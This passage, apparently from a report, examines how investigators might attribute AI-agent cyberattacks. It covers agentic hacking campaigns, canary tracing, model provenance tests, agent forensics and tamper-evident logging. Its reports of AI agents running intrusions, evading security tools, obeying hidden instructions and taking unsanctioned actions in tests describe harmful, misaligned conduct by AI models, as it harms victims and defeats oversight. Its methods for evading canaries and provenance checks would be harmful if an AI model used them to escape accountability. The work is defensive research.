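Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, later gave the grounds for the attribution in an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Klein said that the group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets fit the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off, and seem to have stopped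 during a Chinese holiday. Klein said Anthropic had further evidence that it could not reveal.

The overlaps are probably the strongest of these grounds, but Anthropic has not published them, so their strength is hard to judge. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, which would interest many other governments too. The holiday narrows down the time zone, but people outside mainland China celebrate many of the same holidays, and anyone could imitate the pattern. CyberScoop describes the timing details as circumstantial, which seems right.

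The activity followed office hours even though an AI agent ran the operation, because people still had to approve the important steps. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving permission to go ahead. Claude did not move on to the next stage until somebody had looked at its results, so the hours in the logs partly reflected when people were working.

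Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, meaning traces such as server addresses and file fingerprints that other people can check. Klein answered that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. Jen Easterly, who used to run the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted more detail, such as the prompts and the model's failures.

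Publishing the indicators would have let outsiders look for the same servers in their own records and test the claimed overlaps, though it would not have proved that China was responsible. Anthropic's partners may have made these checks, but people who distrust Anthropic and its partners have no way to make them.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, questioned why Chinese state hackers, who have private models of their own, would use an American service that was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. A simpler possibility is that Claude was good at the job and the hackers expected to get away with it. The odd choice of service would also fit a false flag, though nothing in the public evidence suggests one.

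China replied, as it usually does, that it opposes hacking and objects to accusations made without evidence. A government would say this whether or not it was guilty, but Anthropic had published so little of its evidence that China had nothing specific to answer.

### An attack with nobody at the keyboard

A year later, Google reported an attack that did not need anyone's approval. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google's analysts call "exploit_agent." The system watches for security updates to widely used software and compares the code before and after each update to identify the flaw. It then writes an attack and launches it against systems that do not yet have the update. Google's analysts believe this is the first time AI has handled every stage of an intrusion. Data on one of the attackers' servers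 suggested that they were targeting French media, entertainment and education websites.

Google described the hackers only as Russian-speaking, without naming a state or even a group. It based that description on Russian comments in the code, including an instruction in a configuration file to enter access keys there and not in a chat.

The evidence supports only this modest claim. Millions of people outside Russia speak Russian. Comments are also far easier to forge than a Rich header, and an AI model will write them in any language it is asked to use, so they might not even show what language the programmer speaks. The note about access keys is slightly better evidence because it looks like practical advice from one user to another, but a careful forger could have written that too.

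Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which contains this finding, also links a different group to China, according to Otto. Google is willing to name countries, so it probably named none here because it lacked the evidence.

In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic could examine when people approved the next step. A fully automated system needs no such approvals, so investigators will have to look for evidence of its owners building it, paying for it and collecting the results.

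### When many attackers run the same tools

On December 1, 2026, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* warned about tools that let AI agents carry out much of an intrusion by themselves. CISA lists ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. It has responded to "numerous" incidents involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organizations, but it does not say who was behind any of them.

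ARTEX is the best-known of these tools. Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer, released it as free software in July 2026, supposedly for authorized security testing. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that Li abandoned the project in October and denied responsibility for its misuse. By then it was too late to withdraw the tool, and for *'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'*, Cox (2026) spoke to several people who were still handing out copies.

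CISA says that the frameworks increase the speed and scale of attacks but don't change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. Defenders' existing precautions therefore still work, but attribution is harder, because analysts often recognize a group by its habits, and everyone who runs ARTEX now has many of the same habits. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used it. Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* that the tool's users include Chinese and North Korean state hackers as well as criminals.

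An ARTEX attack is fairly easy to recognize because the tool doesn't disguise its activity by default and sends large bursts of varied requests at machine speed. Investigators may therefore quickly identify which tool was used on the hospital without getting any closer to identifying who used it. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, reports a link between these frameworks and recent breaches at the CIA and the US Treasury, but the country where a tool was made is no better evidence of the attacker's nationality than the country where a model was made.

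If an AI agent writes new code for each victim, investigators looking for code reuse may also have no older version to compare it with. Otto reports that Italy's cybersecurity agency saw agents write malicious code on the spot to get past security tools.

Working hours also become less useful as a clue. Microsoft points out that agents can work through nights, weekends and holidays. In the attacks on customers of the software company ConnectWise, Microsoft counted 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute, according to Greig. That traffic does not show the operator's schedule. It might still show up in the model provider's logs or in the times when somebody logs in to collect stolen data, but the victim will usually not see this evidence.

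Analysts have often taken skill and scale as signs of a state, but that inference is also getting weaker. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports an FBI warning that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. Klein thought that the GTG-1002 campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI. But not everyone can use these tools well yet. Ian Gray of the security firm Flashpoint told Otto that people on Russian-language forums are asking for tutors and offering to work for free to learn. If someone starts selling the frameworks as a paid service, as Gray expects, attackers will need even less skill.

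The choice of targets is weaker evidence of who is behind an attack when an AI agent tries hundreds of organizations and keeps access to any it can break into. What the attackers do once inside may be better evidence. A spy service and a gang could both use ARTEX to break into the same hospital, but the gang would probably demand a ransom, while the spies might look up a few specific patients and leave quietly. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people made the final decision about which data to take, so that choice still reflected what they wanted.

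Infrastructure is more reliable evidence. Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise campaign to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with China's government, because server addresses made public after the attack matched addresses from its own investigations. The group had adopted a new tool but kept some of its old servers. However, Microsoft also warns that ARTEX users can and do change their addresses. The match also connects the attack only to Storm-0940, so the accusation against China depends on Microsoft's earlier work on the group.

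CrowdStrike, another security firm, reported on two campaigns that used ARTEX. *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) leaves the attacker unidentified. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published three weeks later, ties the other campaign to an espionage group that the company already tracked. The use of ARTEX cannot explain why CrowdStrike identified only one of the attackers.

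Informants and intercepted messages should lose the least value as evidence when an AI agent carries out an attack, because the agent's owners still talk to one another. People will also still be careless, and AI tools may give them new ways to be, since users tell these tools a lot and the sessions can be saved. In the South Korean case, CrowdStrike found personal details linked to a suspect while analyzing AI coding-tool sessions and the attacker's infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026).

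*CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the details pointed to a 26-year-old in Guangdong province, but that CrowdStrike could not confirm the link. China's Foreign Ministry denied any knowledge of the attacks. Even if CrowdStrike had the right name, it would only have identified the person at the keyboard, who could be a criminal or a contractor working for the state. The attacker could also have used someone else's identity.

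## Linking an action to a model, an account and a developer

If the agent that attacked the hospital ran on a hosted model, the hosting company will have the operator's account on file, and finding that account may be quicker than comparing servers and code. But the company may have been handling many thousands of other sessions that night, and the hospital saw only the agent's actions, so it has no obvious way to tell the company which session was the agent's.

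### Marking what the agent reads

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the agent's actions to the account. Investigators put a canary, a distinctive piece of content, where the agent will read it. The agent has to pass what it reads to its model, so the canary ends up in the hosting company's logs beside an account. The protocol has four steps:

1. An authorized body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, chooses some canaries and puts them in the agent's path.
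2. It records when the agent read them, then sends the canaries and a narrow time window to every hosting company that takes part.
3. Each company searches the sessions that were active in that window.
4. The company ranks the matching sessions. It can warn or suspend the customer itself, or give investigators the account details under legal process.

The search happens inside the company, so investigators don't see unrelated customers' sessions.

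If the agent answers messages or phone calls, investigators can contact it. Otherwise they have to guess where it will go next. In the hospital case, they might notice that the agent was working through the servers in order. They could then leave a marked file on the next server, with an alarm that goes off when anything opens it. If they guess wrong, the agent never reads the file, and they lose only time.

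A *lexical canary* is an exact string, such as an invented case number or a random filename, that the company can find with an ordinary text search. But the string disappears if a harmless summarizing tool, a filter the attacker has built, or anything else rewrites the text before it reaches the model.

A *semantic canary* is a property of the content that survives rewording, such as a caller's anger or the fact that a web page belongs to a small local business. The company looks for it with a classifier, a small model trained to recognize such properties. Many ordinary sessions involve an angry caller, so one property isn't enough to identify the session. Investigators therefore list *n* properties, secretly pick *k* of them at random, and work all *k* into what the agent reads. A session matches if the classifier finds at least *m* of the *k*.

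The attacker may know the whole list but not which properties the investigators picked. To be certain of escaping, the attacker has to remove at least *n* − *m* + 1 of the listed properties from everything its agent reads, which is 28 if there are 30 properties and the threshold is three. Investigators also try to choose properties that the agent needs for its task, so removing them makes the agent perform worse.

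### How well canaries work

Chocron and colleagues tested canaries in synthetic chat conversations, on real web pages, and in fifteen hacking exercises that an agent attempted with a small open-weight model. When nobody filtered the agent's input, text searches found every lexical canary in the conversations and the hacking exercises. For semantic canaries, the researchers picked five properties at a time and got these results:

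| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Found, no evasion | Found after rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In the rephrasing test, the attacker rewords everything without knowing the list of planted properties. In targeted rewriting, it knows the list and changes every listed property it finds. This defeats the method in most conversations, which are short and express each property in only a few places. Investigators can still identify some rewritten conversations by planting more properties. With nine, the company found 84.7% of them. The rewriting also doubled the length of messages and removed more than a quarter of their names and numbers, which would presumably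 hinder an agent running a scam.

Even a low rate of false matches could flag many innocent sessions. If 10,000 sessions were active in the time window, a rate of 1.5% would put about 150 innocent sessions on the list, and a rate of 10.6% would put more than 1,000 there. Requiring all five properties on web pages cuts false matches to 2.0%, but the company then finds only 86.3% of the marked pages. The result is a list of leads, as the researchers also describe it. Investigators could shorten the list by repeating the process with new properties. If false matches were independent, a second round would reduce 150 innocent sessions to about two, but they probably aren't fully independent, since an unusual session could match twice.

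The classifier may also be somewhat less accurate than these figures suggest. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more data to analyze. The false-match rate for hacking comes from only 150 sessions, and the researchers chose the classifier's sensitivity for that test after seeing the results.

The computing needed for a text search grew in proportion to the number of sessions, up to the 13,000 that the researchers tried. A large company would have many more, so investigators need to know fairly precisely when the action happened. Semantic canaries take more computing, because the classifier has to process every session.

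### When the agent has gone, or the company is a suspect

If the agent had finished with the hospital by morning, it would be too late to plant a canary. But Chocron and colleagues note that any string can serve as a lexical canary if it is long enough and unique within the window, so text from the hospital's own files might work. The agent will have read server names, error messages and lists of files, and the hospital could ask hosting companies to search their logs for one of these. The search would work only if the companies had kept their logs and the attacker had not filtered the text. The hospital would also need to choose a string that revealed nothing about its patients.

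The protocol assumes that the hosting company is honest. This is reasonable if a criminal has rented the company's model and the company wants to get rid of them. If the company or its government is a suspect, a reply that nothing matched is much weaker evidence. The agent might have used a different company's model, or the hosting company might have deleted the session or be lying. A match is more informative, but it identifies only an account, which somebody may have stolen.

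An agent's behavior may also help investigators work out which company to ask. For *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) set up a website and recorded how six kinds of web agent connected to it and moved around its pages. Their classifier distinguished the six from one another, from people and from ordinary web crawlers with 100% accuracy. But identifying the agent product may not reveal the model. Three of the six were open-source products that the researchers had connected to the same OpenAI model.

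In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which model was running an agent from the agent's clicks, scrolling and timing. Their classifier chose among 14 models and scored up to 96% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and mistaken identifications. All the models ran in the same harness, the software that connects a model to a browser. Accuracy fell almost to chance when they switched to a harness the classifier had not seen, and a serious attacker would probably have its own harness.

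The classifier was also poor at recognizing when a model was missing from its training data. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was included, but when Lugoloobi and colleagues left it out, the classifier did worse than chance at flagging it as unknown in three of four tests. In an investigation, this error could put the wrong company under suspicion. Both studies looked at agents browsing websites, and agents breaking into a network may behave quite differently. The methods might help investigators decide whom to ask first, but they are not good enough to support an accusation.

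### What a seized agent can show

Sometimes investigators get hold of the agent itself, for example by seizing the server it ran on. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines what investigators could learn from an agent in that situation. The researchers used OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. They had it carry out one task at a time on a virtual machine and compared copies of the disk from before and after each task.

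The most useful files were the session transcripts, which contain the user's messages, whatever reasoning the model's provider reveals, and each tool call with its result. Telegram messages also include the sender's name and user ID, so a transcript may help identify the operator.

An investigator starts with a harmful action and works backward through the transcript to see what prompted it. It might be a user's message, an entry in the agent's memory, a scheduled task, or the agent's own earlier reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert sort actions into four categories, which in the hospital case might look like this:

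| Origin of the action | Example |
|---|---|
| Directly instructed | The operator told the agent to shut down the patient records system, and it did |
| Inferred from an ambiguous instruction | The operator wrote "make sure they can't ignore us," and the agent decided that this meant a shutdown |
| Begun by the agent | The operator asked only for a map of the network, and the agent tried a shutdown command on its own initiative |
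| Indeterminate | The records are missing, or they fit more than one of these explanations |

A direct instruction would be strong evidence that whoever sent it meant to harm the hospital. An action the agent took on its own would suggest an accident, though perhaps a very negligent one.

Some of the records are easy to misread. When OpenClaw's main agent gives work to a helper agent, the helper's transcript labels the instructions as coming from a user, although no person wrote them. A scheduled task can run without a recent message, but a person may have requested it weeks earlier. None of the four categories clearly covers an agent that obeyed instructions hidden in a web page.

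Even complete files don't fully show why an agent acted as it did. The providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return only summaries of the model's reasoning, and other research has found that models often don't mention what influenced their answers. OpenClaw doesn't save the full text given to the model when it made a decision, and the memory files included in that text may have changed since. Running the agent again won't fill these gaps, because the same request can lead to different actions. For example, when Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, OpenClaw might create a scheduled task or edit a list of things to check.

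Investigators can also destroy evidence by accident. When OpenClaw starts up, it deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old, so switching on a seized agent could wipe some of them. Those logs help expose tampering. If they contain a tool call that is missing from the transcript, somebody may have edited the transcript.

Other programs may leave much less evidence than OpenClaw. Earlier researchers examined AutoGen, a Microsoft agent framework, and recovered neither reasoning nor a structured record of actions, partly because they weren't looking for them. A careful attacker could build an agent that saves almost nothing.

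### Testing where a model came from

The seized server might also contain a model. Investigators would need to compare it with known models to identify it, because anyone could have changed the filename.

They can do this without looking at the weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, start from the observation that fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset, usually changes a model only slightly. A fine-tuned model will therefore often continue a sentence in the same way as its parent. The researchers give both models the same random prompts and look at the first token (a word or part of a word) that each one produces. The similarity of the two models is

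μ = (prompts on which both models produce the same token) ÷ (all prompts)

This number means little by itself, because unrelated models also agree some of the time. The researchers therefore compare the suspect model with control models that cannot be its parent. They conclude that it descends from the candidate only if μ is higher than the suspect model's similarity to every control, by more than chance would explain. Suppose the model on the server agrees with the model from the company in C on 55% of prompts. That is good evidence of descent if no control gets above 30%, but not if several reach 54%.

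Nikolić and colleagues looked for family relationships among more than 600 public models. With 3,000 prompts per model, they found 80–90% of the relationships that existed, and 90–95% of those they reported were real. When they tested one suspected parent instead of searching among many, almost all of their positive findings were right.

Using more prompts produced more false findings. With a lot of data, the test picks up faint similarities, which two unrelated models may share because they learned from similar text. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random, fewer than 10% of the positive findings were right on the more varied of two benchmarks. A government that disliked the result could reasonably question who chose the controls. The models tested were also small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and nobody had altered them to avoid detection.

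### Comparing the weights

If investigators have the weights of both models, they can compare them directly. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, do this for models built as a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the data passing through it. Most language models have this structure. For each block, they multiply together the weight matrices that produce the correction, which gives a square matrix *M* with *d* rows. They then split *M* in two:

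*M* = (tr(*M*) / *d*) · *I* + *E*

Here tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal entries of *M*, and *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The part along *I* looks much the same in any trained model, so they discard it. The remainder, *E*, is specific to the model and its relatives. They measure how closely the remainders of matching blocks in the two models line up, and average the results. Related models score close to 1 and unrelated ones close to 0.

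Their tests on small language models show what common changes do to the signal:

| How the second model relates to the first | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model, stored at lower numerical precision | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.980 |
| Same model with 30–70% of its weights removed | 0.937 |
| Trained separately | 0.003 |
| Distilled (trained from scratch to imitate the first) | 0.002 |

The method also worked on full-sized public models. Two fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2 scored above 0.99 against the original, while seven unrelated models with the same architecture scored below 0.001. Code Llama, which had much more additional training, scored only 0.336, so heavy retraining weakens the signal. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes similar comparisons that also yield a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much similarity if the two models were independent.

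A thief can shuffle a model's internal units without changing its answers, which defeats some simpler comparisons but not the one by Thakur and Khoury. Directly targeting that comparison's score might work better. In one test on a small network, such an attack lowered the score to the detection threshold and reduced the model's performance by only 1.5%.

The score shows that two models are related, but not which came first. If the model on the server matches the one from the company in C, either could be derived from the other, or both could be derived from an open-weight model that a third company published. The test also works only on models with the same number and size of blocks. Investigators need the developer's original weights to run it, and the developer may refuse to hand them over.

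### Distillation and planted marks

As the table shows, distillation removes all evidence of ancestry, because somebody who trains a new model on the outputs of C's model gets similar behavior without copying any weights. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) points out that working out whose outputs a model learned from is a separate problem, and it needs different tests.

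In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the "teacher" of a "student" model. They measured how much better the student predicted each candidate's text than an earlier version of the student did, and this picked the right teacher out of four candidates for every student they tested. They found it very hard to identify the teacher from the finished student alone. Choosing the candidate whose text the finished student predicted best failed completely for two of the three teachers they tried.

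The result is impressive, but each student had only one teacher, and the researchers knew that the right answer was among the candidates. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) also considers a multiple-choice version of the problem. Such a test can mislead investigators if the real teacher is not on their list, because the closest candidate may still look like the teacher. Rawat and colleagues have a version that can return "none of these." They also warn that developers have already trained many of today's models on one another's outputs. For example, the best match they found for the teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B was DeepSeek's R1. If somebody misused QwQ-32B, a distillation test might lead investigators to suspect DeepSeek, which would be two steps removed from the attack.

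A developer can prepare for the theft of a model by planting a fingerprint in it, typically a secret prompt to which only that model gives a particular answer. False alarms seem to be rare, and *FPEdit* (2025) reports none. But the fingerprints don't always last. *KinGuard* (2026) found that fine-tuning erased one older scheme entirely, and *DNF* (2026) likewise reports that a scheme's success rate fell to 0%. Another scheme, IF, survived fine-tuning perfectly in *DNF*'s tests but was unreliable in *KinGuard*'s. Each paper also introduces its own new fingerprint, which did better, so independent tests would be useful.

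Watermarks, which are statistical patterns in the text a model writes, can survive even distillation, in which a student model is trained on another model's output. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) detected the watermark in about 80% of texts from a student of a watermarked model, and wrongly flagged about 1.4% of texts from students of an unmarked model. This could help when nobody has seized a server, as long as the agent has left enough writing behind, such as long emails to its victims. But the developer checks for the watermark with its own copy of the model, so outsiders may have to take its word for the result. The developer also has to add the watermark before the theft.

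### An open-weight or stolen model on private servers

The hardest case is an operator who runs the model on its own machines in a country that won't cooperate. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case from their protocol because there is no hosting company to search for a canary. Investigators may also have no seized agent to read and no weights to compare. They are left with the evidence on the hospital's network and whatever their intelligence agencies can find.

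If investigators get a copy of the model, they can probably identify its developer, but may still know nothing about who ran it. With an open-weight model, the operator could be anyone who downloaded it. When Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 intrusion, a provenance test on its machines would have correctly identified China's Z.ai as the developer, but the operator was an American company trying to defend itself.

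Stolen weights are worse for the developer, because nobody else was meant to have them. Suppose the model on the server in B matches one that the company in C has never released. The company might have run the attack itself, but an employee could also have sold a copy, an intruder could have taken one, or C's government could have demanded one. The similarity score would be the same in every case. If the company had planted a different fingerprint in each copy it gave to a partner, investigators might be able to tell which copy had leaked, though not necessarily who leaked it.

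The tests can identify only the developer, so a minister who has a score of 0.995 and no other suspect will be tempted to treat the developer, or its government, as the culprit. The score looks precise and may be right, but it concerns only the model's ancestry. Thakur and Khoury warn that others could misuse their method for "unfounded infringement claims," and say that people should combine the scores with release records and human review before drawing conclusions. Accusing a foreign company of sabotage would require much more evidence than that.

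The company in C may hold the evidence that would clear it, such as records of who could copy the weights, how much data left its network, and what its own agents were doing that night. But it would have to show those records to investigators from A, who would have to believe the records were complete.

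## Access to logs and weights

If the company in C agreed to cooperate, investigators from A would need to know what to ask for. Their list might look like this:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Logs linked to accounts | Which account sent the requests, and when | Who was using the account |
| Tool-call records | Which commands the agent issued, and what came back | Whether a person wanted those commands |
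| Exact model version and settings | What the agent was running that night | Who was running it |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and other text the model read | What the operator asked for, and whether hidden instructions reached the agent | Anything the operator wanted but did not write down |
| Training and evaluation records | Whether the developer knew that the model could do this | Whether anyone used that ability on the hospital |
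| Cloud and network records | Whether the company's machines contacted the server in B, or a file the size of the weights left the building | What any encrypted traffic contained |

These records are most useful together. If the company's logs contain a shutdown command at 2:14 a.m. and the hospital's network received the same command a second later, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Cloud and network records are especially useful when they come from an outside provider with no stake in who is found responsible.

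Investigators would also have to work quickly. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks AI evidence by how quickly it disappears. The contents of a chip's memory may last for less than one request. The full text in the model's context window is usually lost when the request ends, unless somebody logged it. Weights and training data last longest, but usually only the developer has them, so the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for the victim to get.

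They advise starting with the available evidence that will disappear soonest. A should therefore ask the company on the first morning to stop deleting logs, and can leave the argument over access to the weights for a few weeks.

### Three levels of access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun organize their whole process model around what an investigator can reach. With *black-box* access, investigators have only a model's inputs, outputs and timing. *Grey-box* access adds logs, prompts and tool-call records, but not the model's internals. *White-box* access means the weights, the training data and the process that produced the model. In the hospital case, each level would answer different questions:

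| Access | Can answer | Cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Is this model capable of such an attack? | Did it carry out this one? |
| Grey-box | Which account gave the orders, and what were they? Did hidden instructions mislead the agent? | Did somebody train the model to behave this way? |
| White-box | Did somebody plant a backdoor or poison the training data? | Who was using the model, unless the logs come too |

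Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the hypothetical example of a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The model's provider, which has white-box access, traces the behavior to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm, which has grey-box access, can show that a suspicious document in the assistant's files does not reproduce the behavior by itself, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator, which has black-box access, can show that the assistant behaves badly, but not whether the fault lies in the model or in what it was reading. The provider has also updated the model by then.

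Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that real access is patchy, and an investigator may have the weights but no training data, or logs but no system prompt. Having one of the three levels of access therefore doesn't guarantee having those below it. Logs matter much more than weights for finding the operator.

White-box methods can also be inconclusive. In large models, tracing a behavior to particular training data is often approximate and hard for others to reproduce, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the results as indications rather than proof. They describe their workflow as a starting framework, and nobody has yet evaluated it on a set of real investigations.

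### Why a rerun may not repeat the act

Investigators who can use the model might give it the same task again to see whether it attacks. But a model's output is usually partly random, and one different word early on can lead an agent to take entirely different actions. The result also depends on the model version, its settings, and the tools and documents available to it. By then, the hospital will have repaired its network, and the company may have updated the model without announcing it.

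Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) show how much runs can vary. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. If every rerun carried the same risk, the chance of ten clean reruns in a row would be

(34/43)¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

Investigators who ran the test ten times would have about a 10% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If an act appeared in only one of 43 runs, ten reruns would miss it 79% of the time. A few clean reruns are therefore weak evidence that the model didn't carry out the attack. A rerun that repeats the attack shows that the model could have done it, but other models might be capable of it too.

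The company could also hand over a better-behaved version of the model than the one that did the damage. To rule this out, investigators would need a verifiable, timestamped link between an action and the exact model, settings and data behind it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this model version attestation and list it as a missing capability.

### When the suspect keeps the logs

If the company in C is a suspect, it could delete or edit the session log from the hospital attack, or invent a log that points to somebody else.

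If the company publishes a hash of each day's logs, it can't rewrite them later without somebody noticing. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. But the hash won't show whether the company left an incriminating session out of the logs before publishing it.

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose a design that also tries to expose omissions. It is meant for systems in which several agents work together, and it starts from the assumption that the suspects produce the record. It works like this:

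1. Before the system runs, the operator signs and publishes a *readiness profile*, which lists the channels it will record, the ones it knows it will not, and how long it will keep the records. Investigators can later tell evidence that never existed from evidence that has gone missing.
2. Recording programs called *witnesses* sit outside the agents' control at five points: when an agent calls a model, uses a tool, messages another agent, writes to memory, or delegates work.
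3. Each witness numbers its entries and puts a hash of the previous entry into the next one. Editing an entry breaks the chain, and removing one leaves a gap in the numbers.
4. The witnesses continuously publish hashes to a public log that nobody can rewrite. The contents stay private until a legal process requires the company to disclose them.

If entry 4,102 is missing from the company's records for that night, the company should have to explain the gap, even though investigators won't know what the entry contained.

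A company that controls its own witnesses could still have them record a false account from the start. Sardianos and colleagues accept that no design can prevent this inside one organization. They propose placing witnesses in several organizations, such as the model host, the toolmaker and the operator, so that a false record in one will contradict the others. This works less well if one government can pressure all of them. The witnesses also record only what passes through them, so a second copy of the model, running on machines not listed in any readiness profile, would leave no gap in their records.

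### Graded findings

HANSARD ties each kind of claim to a minimum grade of evidence:

| Grade | Evidence | What investigators may claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A story that fits the record | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed record from one witness, with proof that nobody changed it or removed entries | What the system recorded |
| E2 | E1, plus replays that test what would have happened otherwise | What caused the harm |
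| E3 | E2, plus independent witnesses in other organizations | Which party was behind it |

For E2, investigators replay the incident with one or more agents switched off and measure how far the probability of harm falls. Call that fall *v*. The difficulty is that an attacker can use spare agents. Suppose two agents were both ready to shut down the hospital's records. Switching off either one changes nothing, because the other does the job, so each agent seems harmless. Sardianos and colleagues call this "attribution laundering" and measure it with

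ρ = (*v* of all agents together − the sum of *v* for each agent alone) ÷ *v* of all agents together

With the two interchangeable agents, ρ = (1 − 0 − 0) ÷ 1 = 1, meaning the group caused the harm although neither agent was decisive. If one agent had to steal a password before the other could use it, switching off either would have saved the hospital, and ρ = (1 − 1 − 1) ÷ 1 = −1. Engineers also build in spare agents for reliability, so a high value does not prove bad intent, and nobody has worked out what score counts as suspicious.

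Nobody has tested HANSARD as a whole. Sardianos and colleagues present an architecture but no working system or experiment, and they don't know whether companies could afford it at full scale. They also say that replays may be impossible if a provider keeps changing its hosted model, in which case investigators should not claim to have reached E2.

The grades are probably too strict for incidents that nobody prepared for. Without sealed recording in advance, HANSARD caps every finding at E0, presumably including the well-corroborated finding that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But the grades would be a useful restraint on a minister who wants to blame a country based on one company's logs.

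### What an innocent company has to lose

An innocent company might still refuse to open its records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. The logs for the night of the attack would also contain the private conversations of thousands of uninvolved customers. If C's army uses the model, the logs might include the army's questions too.

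Sharing weights is riskier than sharing logs, because an inspector could leave with a working copy of the model. C's government might reasonably suspect that A wants the weights more than it wants to find the culprit.

Governments have refused inspections for similar reasons. Wasil and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the United States rejected a proposed verification method for the Biological Weapons Convention over concerns about proprietary information. Refusing access is therefore poor evidence of guilt. But the convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons program while a party to it until defectors exposed the program.

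There are several ways to let investigators learn something without learning everything.

On-site review is the most familiar form of access. Inspectors read the records at the company's offices and take nothing away. Under the START I treaty, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors could visit on short notice, and they monitored some sites continuously. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections on 12 hours' notice, and the accused state can't refuse them. But a company could delete a log in much less than 12 hours, and inspectors would still learn trade secrets from the records they read. Access can also end when relations between states worsen. Russia halted inspections under New START, a successor to START I, in August 2022.

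The developer could make sealed copies of its logs and weights, publish their hashes, and leave the encrypted drives with someone both sides accept. This would guard against later tampering and give diplomats time to negotiate. It would not show that the copies were complete when the developer sealed them, and a drive containing the weights would be a target for theft.

Under agreed queries, investigators give the company a list of search terms, such as server names from the hospital's network, and get back only the matches. This protects other customers' privacy. But investigators have to reveal some of what they know and trust the company to run the search honestly.

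A secure computing environment might reduce the need for trust between the two sides. They agree on a program, run it on the records inside a protected machine, and release only the result. The protection is weakest against anyone with physical possession of the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors that support such environments, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The machine also can't verify that the logs it receives are genuine.

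It would be tempting to combine all four, but an inquiry would need most of the agreements in place before an incident.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were a form of confidential inspection that Anthropic wanted. They show what conclusions different levels of access can support, although they were not incident investigations.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used Anthropic's internal version of the report as its only evidence. METR published the review on October 20. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted it but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards.

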